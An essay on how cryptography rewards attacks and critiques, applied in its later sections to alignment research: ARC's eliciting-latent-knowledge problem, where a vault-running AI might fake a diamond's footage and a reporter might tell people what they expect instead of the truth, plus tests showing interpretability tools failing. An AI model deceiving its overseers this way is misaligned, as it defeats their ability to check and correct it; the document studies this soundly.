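An attack paper can become obsolete if it succeeds, because once everyone abandons the scheme, the scheme's flaw matters to few people unless the attack method also works on something else.

Florian Mendel, Christian Rechberger, Martin Schläffer and Søren Thomsen presented a lasting method, the rebound attack, in 2009, at the start of the SHA-3 competition. They used it to attack reduced versions of two hash functions, Whirlpool and Grøstl. Like other differential attacks, it follows the difference between two inputs through the hash function's rounds. Normally the attacker starts at the first round and hopes that the difference behaves as planned throughout. It is least likely to do so in the middle rounds, where nearly every byte differs.

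A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can start from the middle instead:

1. Choose the differences on either side of the hardest layer of S-boxes.
2. Find byte values that turn one difference into the other. Each S-box handles its own byte, so the attacker can solve them separately, which is cheap.
3. Calculate outwards in both directions and see whether the differences shrink as planned. If they don't, go back and take another solution for the middle.

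The attack now needs luck only for the easier outer rounds. IAIK's *Christian Rechberger receives Test Of Time Award* says that the idea took the field by surprise and hurt several SHA-3 candidates. Fast Software Encryption gave the paper its test-of-time award in 2024, and designers still have to check new hash functions against the method.

In general, though, attacks seem to fare less well in the long run. The IACR gives test-of-time awards to papers that appeared at the same conference 15 years earlier and had a lasting impact, according to *Eurocrypt 2025*, a presentation to members by its president (Abdalla, 2025). Of twelve such awards made between 2019 and 2026 for papers at the three main conferences, only two went to attacks. One was the 2005 SHA-1 paper, and the other was a 2004 paper in which Antoine Joux showed that finding many messages with the same hash takes little more work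 than finding two. The other ten include two lattice-based schemes honoured in 2024 and the two 2026 Eurocrypt winners, on secure computation and efficient engineering, that Aarhus University's *Two Test of Time Awards to Crypto Researchers* describes.

Two in twelve is 17%, compared with 40% for new papers. The twelve are an incomplete set from a different period, and a couple more attacks among them would close much of the gap. But the difference makes sense, because most breaks give researchers nothing to build on, while a good construction can be built on for decades.

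The SIDH attack was an exception, because designers adopted its two-dimensional maps. Newer versions of the signature scheme SQIsign use them to run faster. "New Representations of the AES Key Schedule" showed that AES's key expansion splits into four independent parts, which it says nobody had described in more than 20 years of work on AES. AES remained secure, but the finding explained why a forgery against mixFeed, a candidate in a NIST contest for cryptography on small devices, succeeded 44% of the time.

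A committee may even reward an improvement to an attack that already works. Researchers had shown that the storage company MEGA could recover a customer's private key after 512 logins. A prize-winning paper at PKC 2023, a public-key cryptography conference, cut this to six. Customers could not trust the company either way, so the paper's value lay mostly in its mathematics, which also improved attacks on other problems.

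### Attacks that change what people use

SHA-1 was officially obsolete when the 2017 collision appeared, but plenty of software still relied on it. The Pwnie nomination praised a practical collision because it "moves folks still relying on a deprecated protocol to action".

Marc Stevens, a member of the 2017 team, also helped to build a defence. He had won a young-author prize at Crypto 2013 for a method of detecting collision attacks from only one of the two files. Such attacks use a few known patterns of differences between the two files, so the detector applies each pattern to the file it has, reconstructs the partner that an attacker would have needed and checks whether the two collide. In August 2017, Stevens and Dan Shumow, who had helped to expose the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, presented a faster version for SHA-1. According to ERCIM News, Git, GitHub, Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft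 OneDrive then used it by default.

The Tesla prize paper had an equally direct effect, leading Tesla to issue an update. The Model X key fob used sound cryptography inside a certified security chip, but the attackers got round it through flaws in how the fob updated its software and how a new fob paired with the car. They could open the car within minutes and add a fob of their own. The paper won its prize at CHES even though it left the cryptography unbroken.

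The Levchin Prize, established in 2016, rewards work that has changed the cryptography people use. Two winners a year receive $10,000 each, according to idw's *For the Tamarin Prover* (2026). Past winners include Paul Kocher, who showed how to extract keys by measuring a device's timing and power consumption, and Adi Shamir, who co-invented both the RSA system and differential cryptanalysis. Cas Cremers won one of the 2026 prizes for the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a protocol for attacks or proves that certain kinds do not exist. In 2015 Tamarin helped researchers find and close a gap in a draft of TLS 1.3, which now protects most web traffic.

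An attack doesn't need to have a practical effect to win one of the IACR's own awards. One of the Eurocrypt 2023 winners attacked a broad theoretical class of random number generators. It was faster than earlier attacks, but its running time still grows too fast to threaten anyone's messages. The Diffie–Hellman attack that won at Crypto 2020 broke an assumption for many groups of curves, but not for the ones used in CSIDH, the best-known scheme of that type. Both papers mattered to people deciding which assumptions to build on.

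### Three careers

Xiaoyun Wang was little known outside China before the MD5 collisions. Tsinghua University gave her a chair in 2005. She became a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2017, and in 2019 she became a fellow of the IACR and won China's Future Science Prize, worth $1 million. She and Stevens shared a Levchin Prize in 2020 for their work on hash functions. Wang also led the design of SM3, the Chinese national standard hash function.

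Eli Biham became known for work he did as a doctoral student. He and Shamir, his supervisor, published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Two years later they used it for the first attack on the full Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the main US government cipher, that was faster than trying every 56-bit key. The attack needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts, so it was of little practical use to an eavesdropper. Biham became a professor at the Technion in Israel and later dean of its computer science department. He also helped to design Serpent, which came second to Rijndael in the AES contest.

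IBM's designers of DES had discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and strengthened the cipher against it, but they kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed this only in 1994, so for two decades they got no public credit. Biham and Shamir published their own discovery of the method, and other cryptographers named, taught and extended it.

Ward Beullens finished his doctorate at KU Leuven in 2021, joined IBM Research and won the early-career prize at Crypto 2022 for breaking Rainbow. He had already proposed his own signature scheme, MAYO, which builds on the same older idea as Rainbow but has a far smaller public key. MAYO reached the second round of NIST's contest for additional signature schemes. Because Beullens has spent years breaking such schemes, he comes close to meeting Brian Snow's test for which designers to trust.

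These three are among the most successful attackers in the field, so their careers show what an attack can lead to rather than the typical outcome. The IACR's choice of distinguished lecturers, listed in Abdalla's presentation, gives broader evidence. Kocher spoke in 2024. The IACR chose Kenny Paterson, known for both attacks on TLS and security proofs, for 2025, and Joan Daemen, a designer of AES, for 2026.

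Designers' careers also seem able to survive a break. Bo-Yin Yang was on the team behind Rainbow, whose keys Beullens recovered on a laptop in 2022. In 2025, the IACR made Yang a fellow, and he co-chaired the committee that chose the papers for its Asiacrypt conference that year. If a break ruined designers' careers, they would have good reason to keep their specifications vague or to fight every attack. One case cannot establish how common Yang's experience is, but Rainbow's failure was highly public.

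## Which attacks and criticisms cryptography rewards poorly

Cryptographers give the most recognition to attacks that work. Researchers who make a known attack slightly more efficient, or who look for a new attack and find none, get far less, as do critics who think a whole line of research is misguided. Companies sometimes threaten legal action against people who attack their products.

### Too few people looking for attacks

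Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, thinks that parts of the field do too little cryptanalysis, largely for economic reasons. Her talk *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis* (Heninger, 2024) made roughly this argument:

1. There is little market for cryptanalysis. Companies will pay for schemes that let them do something new, but the people who actually break cryptography are mostly governments and pirates of copy-protected content.
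2. Incentives influence what researchers work on.
3. In some areas, therefore, researchers design much more than they analyse.
4. Weaknesses in those areas come as late surprises.

Her evidence comes from what she called "totally unscientific interviews" with seven researchers. She gave a similar warning that November in a talk at NIST, *Cryptanalynomics* (Heninger, 2024).

Heninger's starkest example is factoring. The RSA system is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its prime factors, which a big quantum computer could do. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing, told Heninger that investment in quantum computers was on the order of $1 billion a year. She estimated that combined funding for work on factoring and a related problem, the discrete logarithm, using ordinary computers was at most in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

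The two figures are not quite comparable because, as Heninger pointed out, people building quantum computers mostly want to talk about simulating chemistry, and code-breaking would be a by-product. But the second figure is still tiny. Heninger estimated that the 2020 factoring record, for an 829-bit number, would cost $240,000 in rented computing, so one such attempt could use up a year's funding. A 1,024-bit number would take about a million core-years (one processor core running for a million years) and cost $90 million.

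A better algorithm could make it far cheaper. The best method for factoring a general number N takes a time of roughly

exp(c × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)), with c ≈ 1.923,

and nobody has improved on this since the early 1990s. Heninger said that lowering c to about 1.526 would make 1,024-bit numbers easy for academics. For a number of that size, the two logarithmic terms multiply to about 31.3. The change would therefore divide the work by about e^(31.3 × 0.397), or 250,000, if nothing else changed. A million core-years would become four.

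Emmanuel Thomé, who leads work on factoring in France, thinks a much faster factoring algorithm is possible. He also told Heninger that researchers could have made a 2013 breakthrough on one kind of discrete logarithm five to ten years earlier. Designers assume in their proofs that such problems are hard, and he thinks this lets people treat the mathematics as settled. Few students study it, because it requires both number theory and serious programming, and the reward is unclear.

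Lattice research has more people and money, but also more to analyse. Thomas Espitau and Martin Albrecht, who study lattice attacks for two companies, were fairly confident in standard assumptions such as learning with errors. They had less confidence in advanced schemes, such as those that compute on encrypted data, whose designers often adjust the assumptions in ways that can hide weaknesses. Heninger concluded that designers were producing more lattice assumptions than the field could analyse. She recommended the problem to graduate students, but added that "a focus on constructions is probably best for employment".

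SIKE doesn't fit her argument well. It came from isogeny research, which had plenty of European funding and where the same people designed and attacked schemes. The break still came as a surprise after eleven years. Its discoverers thought it would have been found sooner if more mathematicians had worked on the problem, but better pay for the existing experts would probably not have helped.

Thomé also thought that cryptanalysis had made up a larger share of the field's papers 25 or 30 years earlier, though he gave no count. Anne Canteaut, a cryptanalyst at the French research institute INRIA, puts the present share at 15–20% in *In Defense of Attacks* (Canteaut, 2026). She suggests that cryptanalysis has less prestige than provable security, takes a lot of time and earns fewer citations.

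That is hard to reconcile with the 40% of recent prizes that went to attack papers, unless the rewards are very uneven. A few spectacular attacks may be rewarded extremely well while the typical attack is rewarded less than the typical design. A student choosing a topic has to consider the typical result and the risk of having no result.

Secret agencies may have the opposite problem. Paul Kocher told Heninger that attackers there get most of the budget and the glory. She linked that imbalance to the short DES key, Dual_EC_DRBG and continuing mistrust of official standards.

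AI companies now have a reason to pay for attacks, because a new attack demonstrates what a model can do. Anthropic spent about $100,000 attacking HAWK, which would be a large part of Heninger's annual figure for factoring. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), Matthew Green asks who will review all these new results and who should get the credit.

### Partial progress and failed attempts

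A complete break is easy to publish because it shows that the designers' claim is false. Partial progress is harder to judge. If a researcher removes one obstacle to faster factoring and several remain, a reviewer has to guess whether the idea will lead to a faster algorithm. A failed attempt to speed up factoring only confirms what everyone already thought. Heninger reported a common complaint that partial results are harder to publish in cryptanalysis than in design.

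Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, are an exception because an attack that breaks one more round than earlier attacks did is plainly an advance. It also shows the designers how much of their safety margin is left.

Most public-key schemes have no rounds to count. Researchers can factor ever larger numbers, but a new record may reflect a bigger computing budget more than a new idea. Lattice research falls somewhere in between. NIST's contest made people care about small improvements in attacks, since losing a few bits of security could force designers to use larger keys. Heninger worried that this interest would fade after the contest.

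The lack of reports on failed attacks matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a scheme. If twenty experts privately try to break it and give up, the published record looks the same as if nobody had tried. A good report of a failed attack describes the methods used, which helps readers judge how likely the attacker was to miss a weakness. It also saves others from repeating the attempt.

Reports of failed attacks are hard to reward, however. A reviewer can test a successful attack, but cannot easily tell whether a failed one took a year of hard work or a half-hearted week. If conferences accepted these reports without judging the effort behind them, researchers would have an incentive to submit many quick attempts.

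Allison Bishop, then at Columbia University, worked with two of her students, Luke Kowalczyk and Kevin Shi, on obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can learn how it works. According to Columbia's *When Does Failure Become a Good Thing?*, they fell short of their goal but learned something from the attempt, and they found no conference that would take a paper about it. Authors in that position usually report whatever smaller result they got as if they had been aiming for it all along.

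In 2019, Bishop and others started CFAIL, the Conference for Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology. The first meeting had seven papers. Its organisers liked that failure in cryptography can be good news. They wrote of a failed attack, "Good! It might be a strong cryptosystem," in a reminder that the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2019) posted as *Submit your failures to CFAIL 2019*.

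Victor Miller received a "Failure to Publish" award, according to CFAIL's *The Conference for Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology*. Miller had found the first efficient way to compute pairings, a tool from the theory of elliptic curves. Reviewers rejected his paper, and for years people cited it as an unpublished manuscript while a branch of cryptography grew out of it.

By its third meeting, CFAIL was a workshop attached to Crypto. The CFAIL (2021) call for papers asked for failed attempts to break or design algorithms and to prove or disprove conjectures. Reviewers would look for clear explanations and widely applicable lessons, which partly answers the worry about rewarding failures that are of no use to others.

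The workshop published no formal proceedings, so a talk there did little for a young researcher's publication list. The organisers therefore arranged for authors to submit full papers to *The Computer Journal*, which ran a special issue in June 2023. Its foreword, *Special Issue on Failed Approaches and Insightful Losses in Cryptology* (Ashur and Mitchell, 2023), blamed the pressure to "publish or perish" for steering researchers towards safe, incremental topics.

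A year later, Heninger was still asking for more reports, in places like CFAIL, of serious attacks on lattices that had not worked. Yilei Chen's failed quantum attack on lattices did become public, but he had posted the paper as a success. When he found that the attack did not work, he left the paper online, hoping that its techniques might be useful elsewhere, as Schneier's post *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) records.

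### Criticising proofs of security

An attacker can show that a scheme's security claim is false. Someone who criticises a research programme usually can't do this, and may accept every theorem while arguing that the theorems mean less than people think.

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes made a criticism of this kind in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), a 2004 preprint later published in the IACR's *Journal of Cryptology*. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to cryptography and produces confusing and misleading papers.

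The best version of their case is in a later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019). They accept that proofs make authors more precise and rule out whole classes of attack. But a scheme can be insecure despite a correctly reasoned proof if the proof describes the protocol inaccurately, defines the adversary unrealistically or relies on false assumptions. Calling the argument a proof also discourages people from examining the scheme further.

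Their most vivid example is Bluetooth pairing. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell gave a "rigorous proof of security" for one way of connecting two devices. Each device picks a secret number and sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, with coordinates x and y. It multiplies the point it receives by its secret number to get a shared key. Both devices then show six digits, and the owner confirms that they match. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published this attack:

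1. Intercept both points and change each y to 0, leaving x as it was.
2. The six digits depend on the x coordinates and some random numbers, but not on y. They still match, so the owner presses OK.
3. Each altered point lies on a different curve, where adding the point to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero. A device with an even secret number therefore ends up with the key 0 in many implementations.
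4. Both secret numbers are even one time in four. The two devices then share a key that the attacker knows.

Lindell treated each point as a single object and assumed the six digits depended on all of it. In that version of the protocol, the digits would almost certainly have differed, and the owner would have noticed.

Koblitz and Menezes also complain about loose reductions. Suppose a proof converts an attack taking time T into a solution to a hard problem taking time 2^40 × T, with the same chance of success. The factor of 2^40 is the tightness gap. The proof guarantees only that the attack takes at least 2^−40 times as long as solving the problem.

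For one set of parameters, they cite a gap of 2^504 in a well-known theorem that connects learning with errors to a worst-case lattice problem. Even if someone could solve learning with errors in one step, the theorem would yield only a quantum algorithm that solves the lattice problem in 2^504 steps. An algorithm that slow would surprise nobody, so the theorem gives no practical assurance at those parameters.

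A proof can sometimes mislead a designer. Hugo Krawczyk modified the key-agreement protocol MQV so that he could prove it secure. He left out a check on public keys because the proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included that check to stop a known attack, to which some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable. The flaw was real, although Menezes, who pointed it out, was not neutral because he had co-designed MQV.

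Oded Goldreich, a theorist at the Weizmann Institute, had replied to the original paper in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006). His tone was scornful, but his main argument is strong. An adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide to what is safe. A rigorous argument from a clear definition covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the adversary stays within the stated computing limits.

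Goldreich thought that his opponents had also missed what changed in the 1980s, when cryptographers began to define security carefully. If we call a cipher secure when nobody can work out the key, then a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged would pass. If we call it secure when nobody can recover the whole message, then a cipher that encrypts only the second half would pass. People had proved schemes secure under definitions much like these, and others later broke the schemes. Goldreich blamed the definitions and wanted better ones.

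Koblitz and Menezes had taken contrived counterexamples as a reassuring sign that researchers could not find natural ones. Goldreich defended using contrived examples, replying that they often show a conceptual mistake more clearly because realistic cases have distracting details. He added that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks had also once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems.

Goldreich did not defend every proof. Many proofs treat a hash function as if it were a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model. Goldreich wanted to abolish the model because people took proofs in it as evidence of security when they were only a sanity check. Koblitz and Menezes were more comfortable with the model than he was.

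The Bluetooth attack came after Goldreich's essay, but both sides could use it. Goldreich could say that Lindell had analysed the wrong protocol and that a more careful model would have exposed the flaw. Koblitz and Menezes could answer that the proof had stood for nine years and that users could not have known the model was wrong. They are right that a proof deserves less trust than the word "proof" suggests, but their examples do not show that an unproved scheme is safer. The attacks they describe are also a reason for more cryptanalysis. Heninger argued that cryptanalysis would still be needed even if proofs were unconditional, because attacks show designers which properties they should try to prove.

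### How the field treated the critics

Some cryptographers told Ueli Maurer, the editor of the *Journal of Cryptology*, that the critique did not belong in the journal. In his *Editor's Note* (Maurer, 2007), he created a new category for it, the "position paper". Such papers could contain opinions and did not need theorems, but they had to be technically interesting, separate opinion from fact, and not be offensive. He invited more of them but warned that the journal would be very selective.

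Koblitz then wrote a harsher article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, which reaches mathematicians in every field. Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer, called its publication "inexcusable" in his post *The Koblitz Controversy* (Katz, 2007). He thought the earlier papers had raised some valid points, but resented how often Koblitz was invited to speak when nobody from the other side was. Commenting on the post, Barak objected that Koblitz would choose a protocol without a security analysis over an equally fast one that had been analysed. He argued that formal definitions let researchers build on and correct each other's work.

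Others were more sympathetic. The theorist Richard Lipton wrote in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) that Koblitz had made serious points, and joked that saying so might cost him his "theory membership card". Menezes gave a talk on the criticisms at Eurocrypt 2012.

Koblitz and Menezes report that both reviews of *Another look at security definitions* (2013) were very unfavourable. The editor of *Advances in Mathematics of Communications* published it anyway, and the journal invited the pair to join its editorial board. On their website, *Another Look at Provable Security*, they warn against people who suppress other views by dominating programme committees and editorial boards.

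They published repeatedly and spoke to large audiences, so their history does not look much like suppression. But twice they needed an editor willing to overrule objections, whereas an attacker with a working program can usually convince a hostile referee by letting the referee run it. Koblitz was also already famous, and a doctoral student with the same criticisms would probably have had more trouble publishing them.

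### Legal threats

Groups outside the cryptographic community also decide what an attacker stands to lose. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium formed to prevent music piracy, invited the public to defeat four watermarks and two other protections. A watermark is a signal hidden in a recording that a device can detect but a listener should not hear. Slashdot reported that contestants could claim a cash prize only if they kept their methods secret.

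Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues took up the challenge, declined the money, and reported defeating all four watermarks. According to *Reading Between the Lines*, SDMI gave contestants no documentation and no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the marks. A failure to break the watermarks under those conditions would have been weak evidence that they were secure.

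On 9 April 2001, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America, wrote to Felten, Princeton officials and the organisers of the workshop where the team planned to present. The Electronic Frontier Foundation published the letter as *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes Oppenheim's warning that disclosure "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that restricts getting round copy protection.

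On 26 April, Felten (2001) read a statement at the workshop announcing that the team would not present the paper, which he said the workshop's reviewers had recommended enthusiastically. The industry association then said it had never intended to sue. Scott Craver, a member of the team, presented the paper that August at the USENIX Security Symposium. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory because he expected the same organisations to keep trying to suppress such work.

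In 2013 Volkswagen went to court over Megamos Crypto, a secret cipher in the immobilisers of millions of cars. An immobiliser stops the engine from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University, had found ways to recover the chip's 96-bit secret key. USENIX Security had accepted their paper, and they had told the chip's manufacturer about the problem nine months before the planned presentation.

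The High Court in London granted a temporary injunction that June. The researchers had worked out the cipher from a locksmith's program sold on the internet, and the judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. He weighed academic freedom against the risk of car theft and decided the details should stay secret until a trial. Five years earlier, a Dutch court had let Garcia, Verdult and their colleagues at Radboud publish the MIFARE Classic cipher, whose design they recovered by studying the cards and readers.

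The Megamos paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2015, after Volkswagen agreed to a version with one sentence removed. The injunction had kept the analysis from car owners and other researchers for two years, while the cipher remained in the locksmith's program, which had been on sale since 2009.

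## What would count as a break in alignment research

Recovering a car's secret key plainly counted as breaking the cipher, so the judge in the Megamos case never had to decide whether the researchers had broken it. Alignment researchers seldom get such a clear result, and people who call a proposal broken may mean quite different things.

A counterexample describes a case in which a proposal's assumptions hold but its promised result does not. A refutation is an experiment or proof showing that a published claim is false. A critique argues that a method or research programme is misguided, without pointing to a single decisive failure. Koblitz and Menezes wrote a critique of security proofs.

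An attack that someone can run on a real cipher is both a counterexample and a refutation. In alignment research, a counterexample is often not a refutation, because many proposals are meant for AI systems that nobody has built yet, and a critic can describe how such a proposal would fail but cannot demonstrate the failure.

### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, built its early research around the search for counterexamples. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, introduce their problem with a story about a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and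 carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a fake on the pedestal, or with a camera that no longer shows the room, and the footage would look as good as if the diamond were safe. The predictor could hardly predict that footage correctly without somehow representing what had really happened. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

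Christiano and colleagues start with the proposal most people would try first. It adds a second output to the network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. They hope it will also answer truthfully in hard cases, where people cannot tell.

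To look for a counterexample, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows to show which depend on which and probabilities attached. Let s be the predictor's estimate of everything going on in the vault, v the predicted footage and a the actions. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The **direct translator** answers T(s), where T translates the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, T finds the point with the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag".
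- The **human simulator** answers H(v, a), which is what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions.

In the easy cases people are right, so T(s) = H(v, a) and both reporters get every answer correct. Nothing in the training data favours the truthful one. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Otherwise, the two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI finds a plan that fools people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

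### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between two players:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case in which it might fail.
3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the case is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. If it fails, the builder has to find another proposal.

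To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question and has the knowledge to answer it correctly, but gives a plainly wrong answer. A model that correctly predicts the effects of a theft but answers that no theft occurred would qualify. Cases where people could disagree about the right answer do not count. The builder's solution must also require at most slightly more computation than training the same AI without it. These rules largely define what counts as a break, as a security claim does for a cipher.

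The first rounds went like this:

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer with confidence | The reporter says what a human observer would believe |
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage | The reporter reasons as well as it can from everything that people know |
| Have AI assistants teach people new science first | Ordinary training may pick up knowledge more cheaply than science does, so people cannot catch up within the budget |
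| Search for the change to people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions | The best picture may have no place for things like diamonds, so people can no longer answer the question |

The second proposal fixes the original flaw. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the person running the vault exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training. But a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses gives the right answer every time in training. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands, and the vault's AI might find one.

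For the third proposal, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. They conclude that several well-known plans for supervising AI with AI would not solve ELK even if all their other problems were solved.

Better training data did not seem to be enough, so the builder also tried to favour truthful reporters directly. *ELK prize results* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest that paid outsiders for proposals, discusses one way to do this. The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is real or only looks real, while the direct translator's answers differ. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

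### What an ELK counterexample proves

The breaker doesn't have to show that training would produce the bad reporter, and Christiano and colleagues admit they don't know which of the two reporters it would produce. A test case only has to be logically consistent and physically possible, however unlikely. They accept that no real network reasons purely with a Bayes net, but they argue that real networks probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy system and fail on a simple one.

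An ELK counterexample therefore disproves only the very strong claim that a proposal works no matter what the predictor is like. It is closer to the gap Inoue and Minematsu first noticed in the proof of OCB2 than to the forgery they later found. They tried to repair the proof, whereas the builder in the ELK game has to abandon the proposal after a counterexample, before anyone knows whether it would fail in practice.

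Rejecting a proposal over an imagined case makes sense if you share ARC's reasons. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems gain that ability, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also think they can work through ideas faster with simple imagined cases than with experiments. Someone who expects more gradual progress and plenty of warning has less reason to reject a proposal over a case that may never arise.

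Others want a demonstration before they call something a break. One participant in the discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* complained that almost nobody had demonstrated a break in alignment, and quoted with approval a rule that critics should earn status only for failures they have demonstrated, at least in a toy program. That rule is too strict, because it would have given Shumow and Ferguson no credit for exposing the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, which they could not exploit themselves. It does guard against critics who invent problems that would never occur, though, and an untested counterexample in alignment is more open to that suspicion than Shumow and Ferguson's finding, which was at least based on the algebra of the actual scheme.

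### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can test claims about existing networks. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. If the map for a picture of a bird highlights the bird, the network seems to have used the right part of the image.

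In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether several popular kinds of saliency map depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. The randomised network could no longer classify images, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

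Plain gradient maps, which measure how much each pixel affects the output, passed the tests. Maps made by a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were randomized. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector does that too without using the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

A newer interpretability tool has failed some similar tests. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f, in which nearly all entries are zero. It then uses f to build an approximation x̂ of the original list. In a standard version, training minimises

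‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of f),

where none of the entries is negative and λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Each entry of f is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept in the model, such as a famous bridge or a bug in computer code, and they judge this by reading the texts for which it is active.

Thomas Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). In an automated test, the SAEs' latents were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. The test has a language model describe each latent, then measures how well the description predicts when the latent is active. An SAE's latents can therefore have neat descriptions without reflecting anything the model has learned.

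In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training data. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

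Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison the same year, across 113 labelled datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as very few examples or wrong labels. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

The most direct test came in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Anton Korznikov and colleagues. They built artificial activations out of known features so that they could check which features an SAE recovered. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, where nobody knows the true features, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part stayed fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69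 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing a model's behaviour in a targeted way.

These experiments refute the claims that a readable latent must reflect something the model has learned, and that an SAE that approximates the activations well has found the right features. The 9% figure depends on how closely the artificial features resemble those in real models, which nobody knows. None of the results shows that SAEs are useless. In a 2025 paper, Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the failures concern concepts researchers can already name, and that SAEs are still good for discovering unexpected ones.

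### Critiques

*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is an example of a critique. It argues that without a mature science of AI it is "prohibitively difficult" to build an organisation that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones, and that some parts of a design will have to work at the first high-stakes attempt. No single experiment could prove or disprove either point. A defender of some alignment method could accept both and keep working on it, because neither point shows where that method fails.

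Cryptographers reward breaks for reasons that rest on facts about ciphers. Those facts may not be true of AI systems, so the same reasons may not justify copying cryptography in alignment research.

### Designers judging their own proposals

The case for distrusting designers who vouch for their own ciphers applies almost unchanged to the ELK game when ARC's researchers play both sides. They are looking for a strategy for which they "can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard", and the designer of an amateur cipher reports the same thing. Each new proposal removes the flaw the breaker just found, much as Schneier's client repaired his cipher until the reviewers ran out of time. However, Christiano and colleagues say only that a proposal which got that far would be ready for people to start testing in practice, and they don't treat its survival as proof. They also published their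 failed proposals, which ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, counts among the report's main contributions.

Overlooked flaws may also do more damage in AI. *AI safety mindset* compares the field with computer security, where a defender faces intelligent adversaries who look for any weakness. An AI designer could face something similar without any human enemy, because a very capable AI might find unforeseen ways to achieve whatever it is optimising for. In the diamond story, the system searches for footage that looks good, and if faking the diamond is the easiest way to get it, the search may find that method without anyone intending to deceive.

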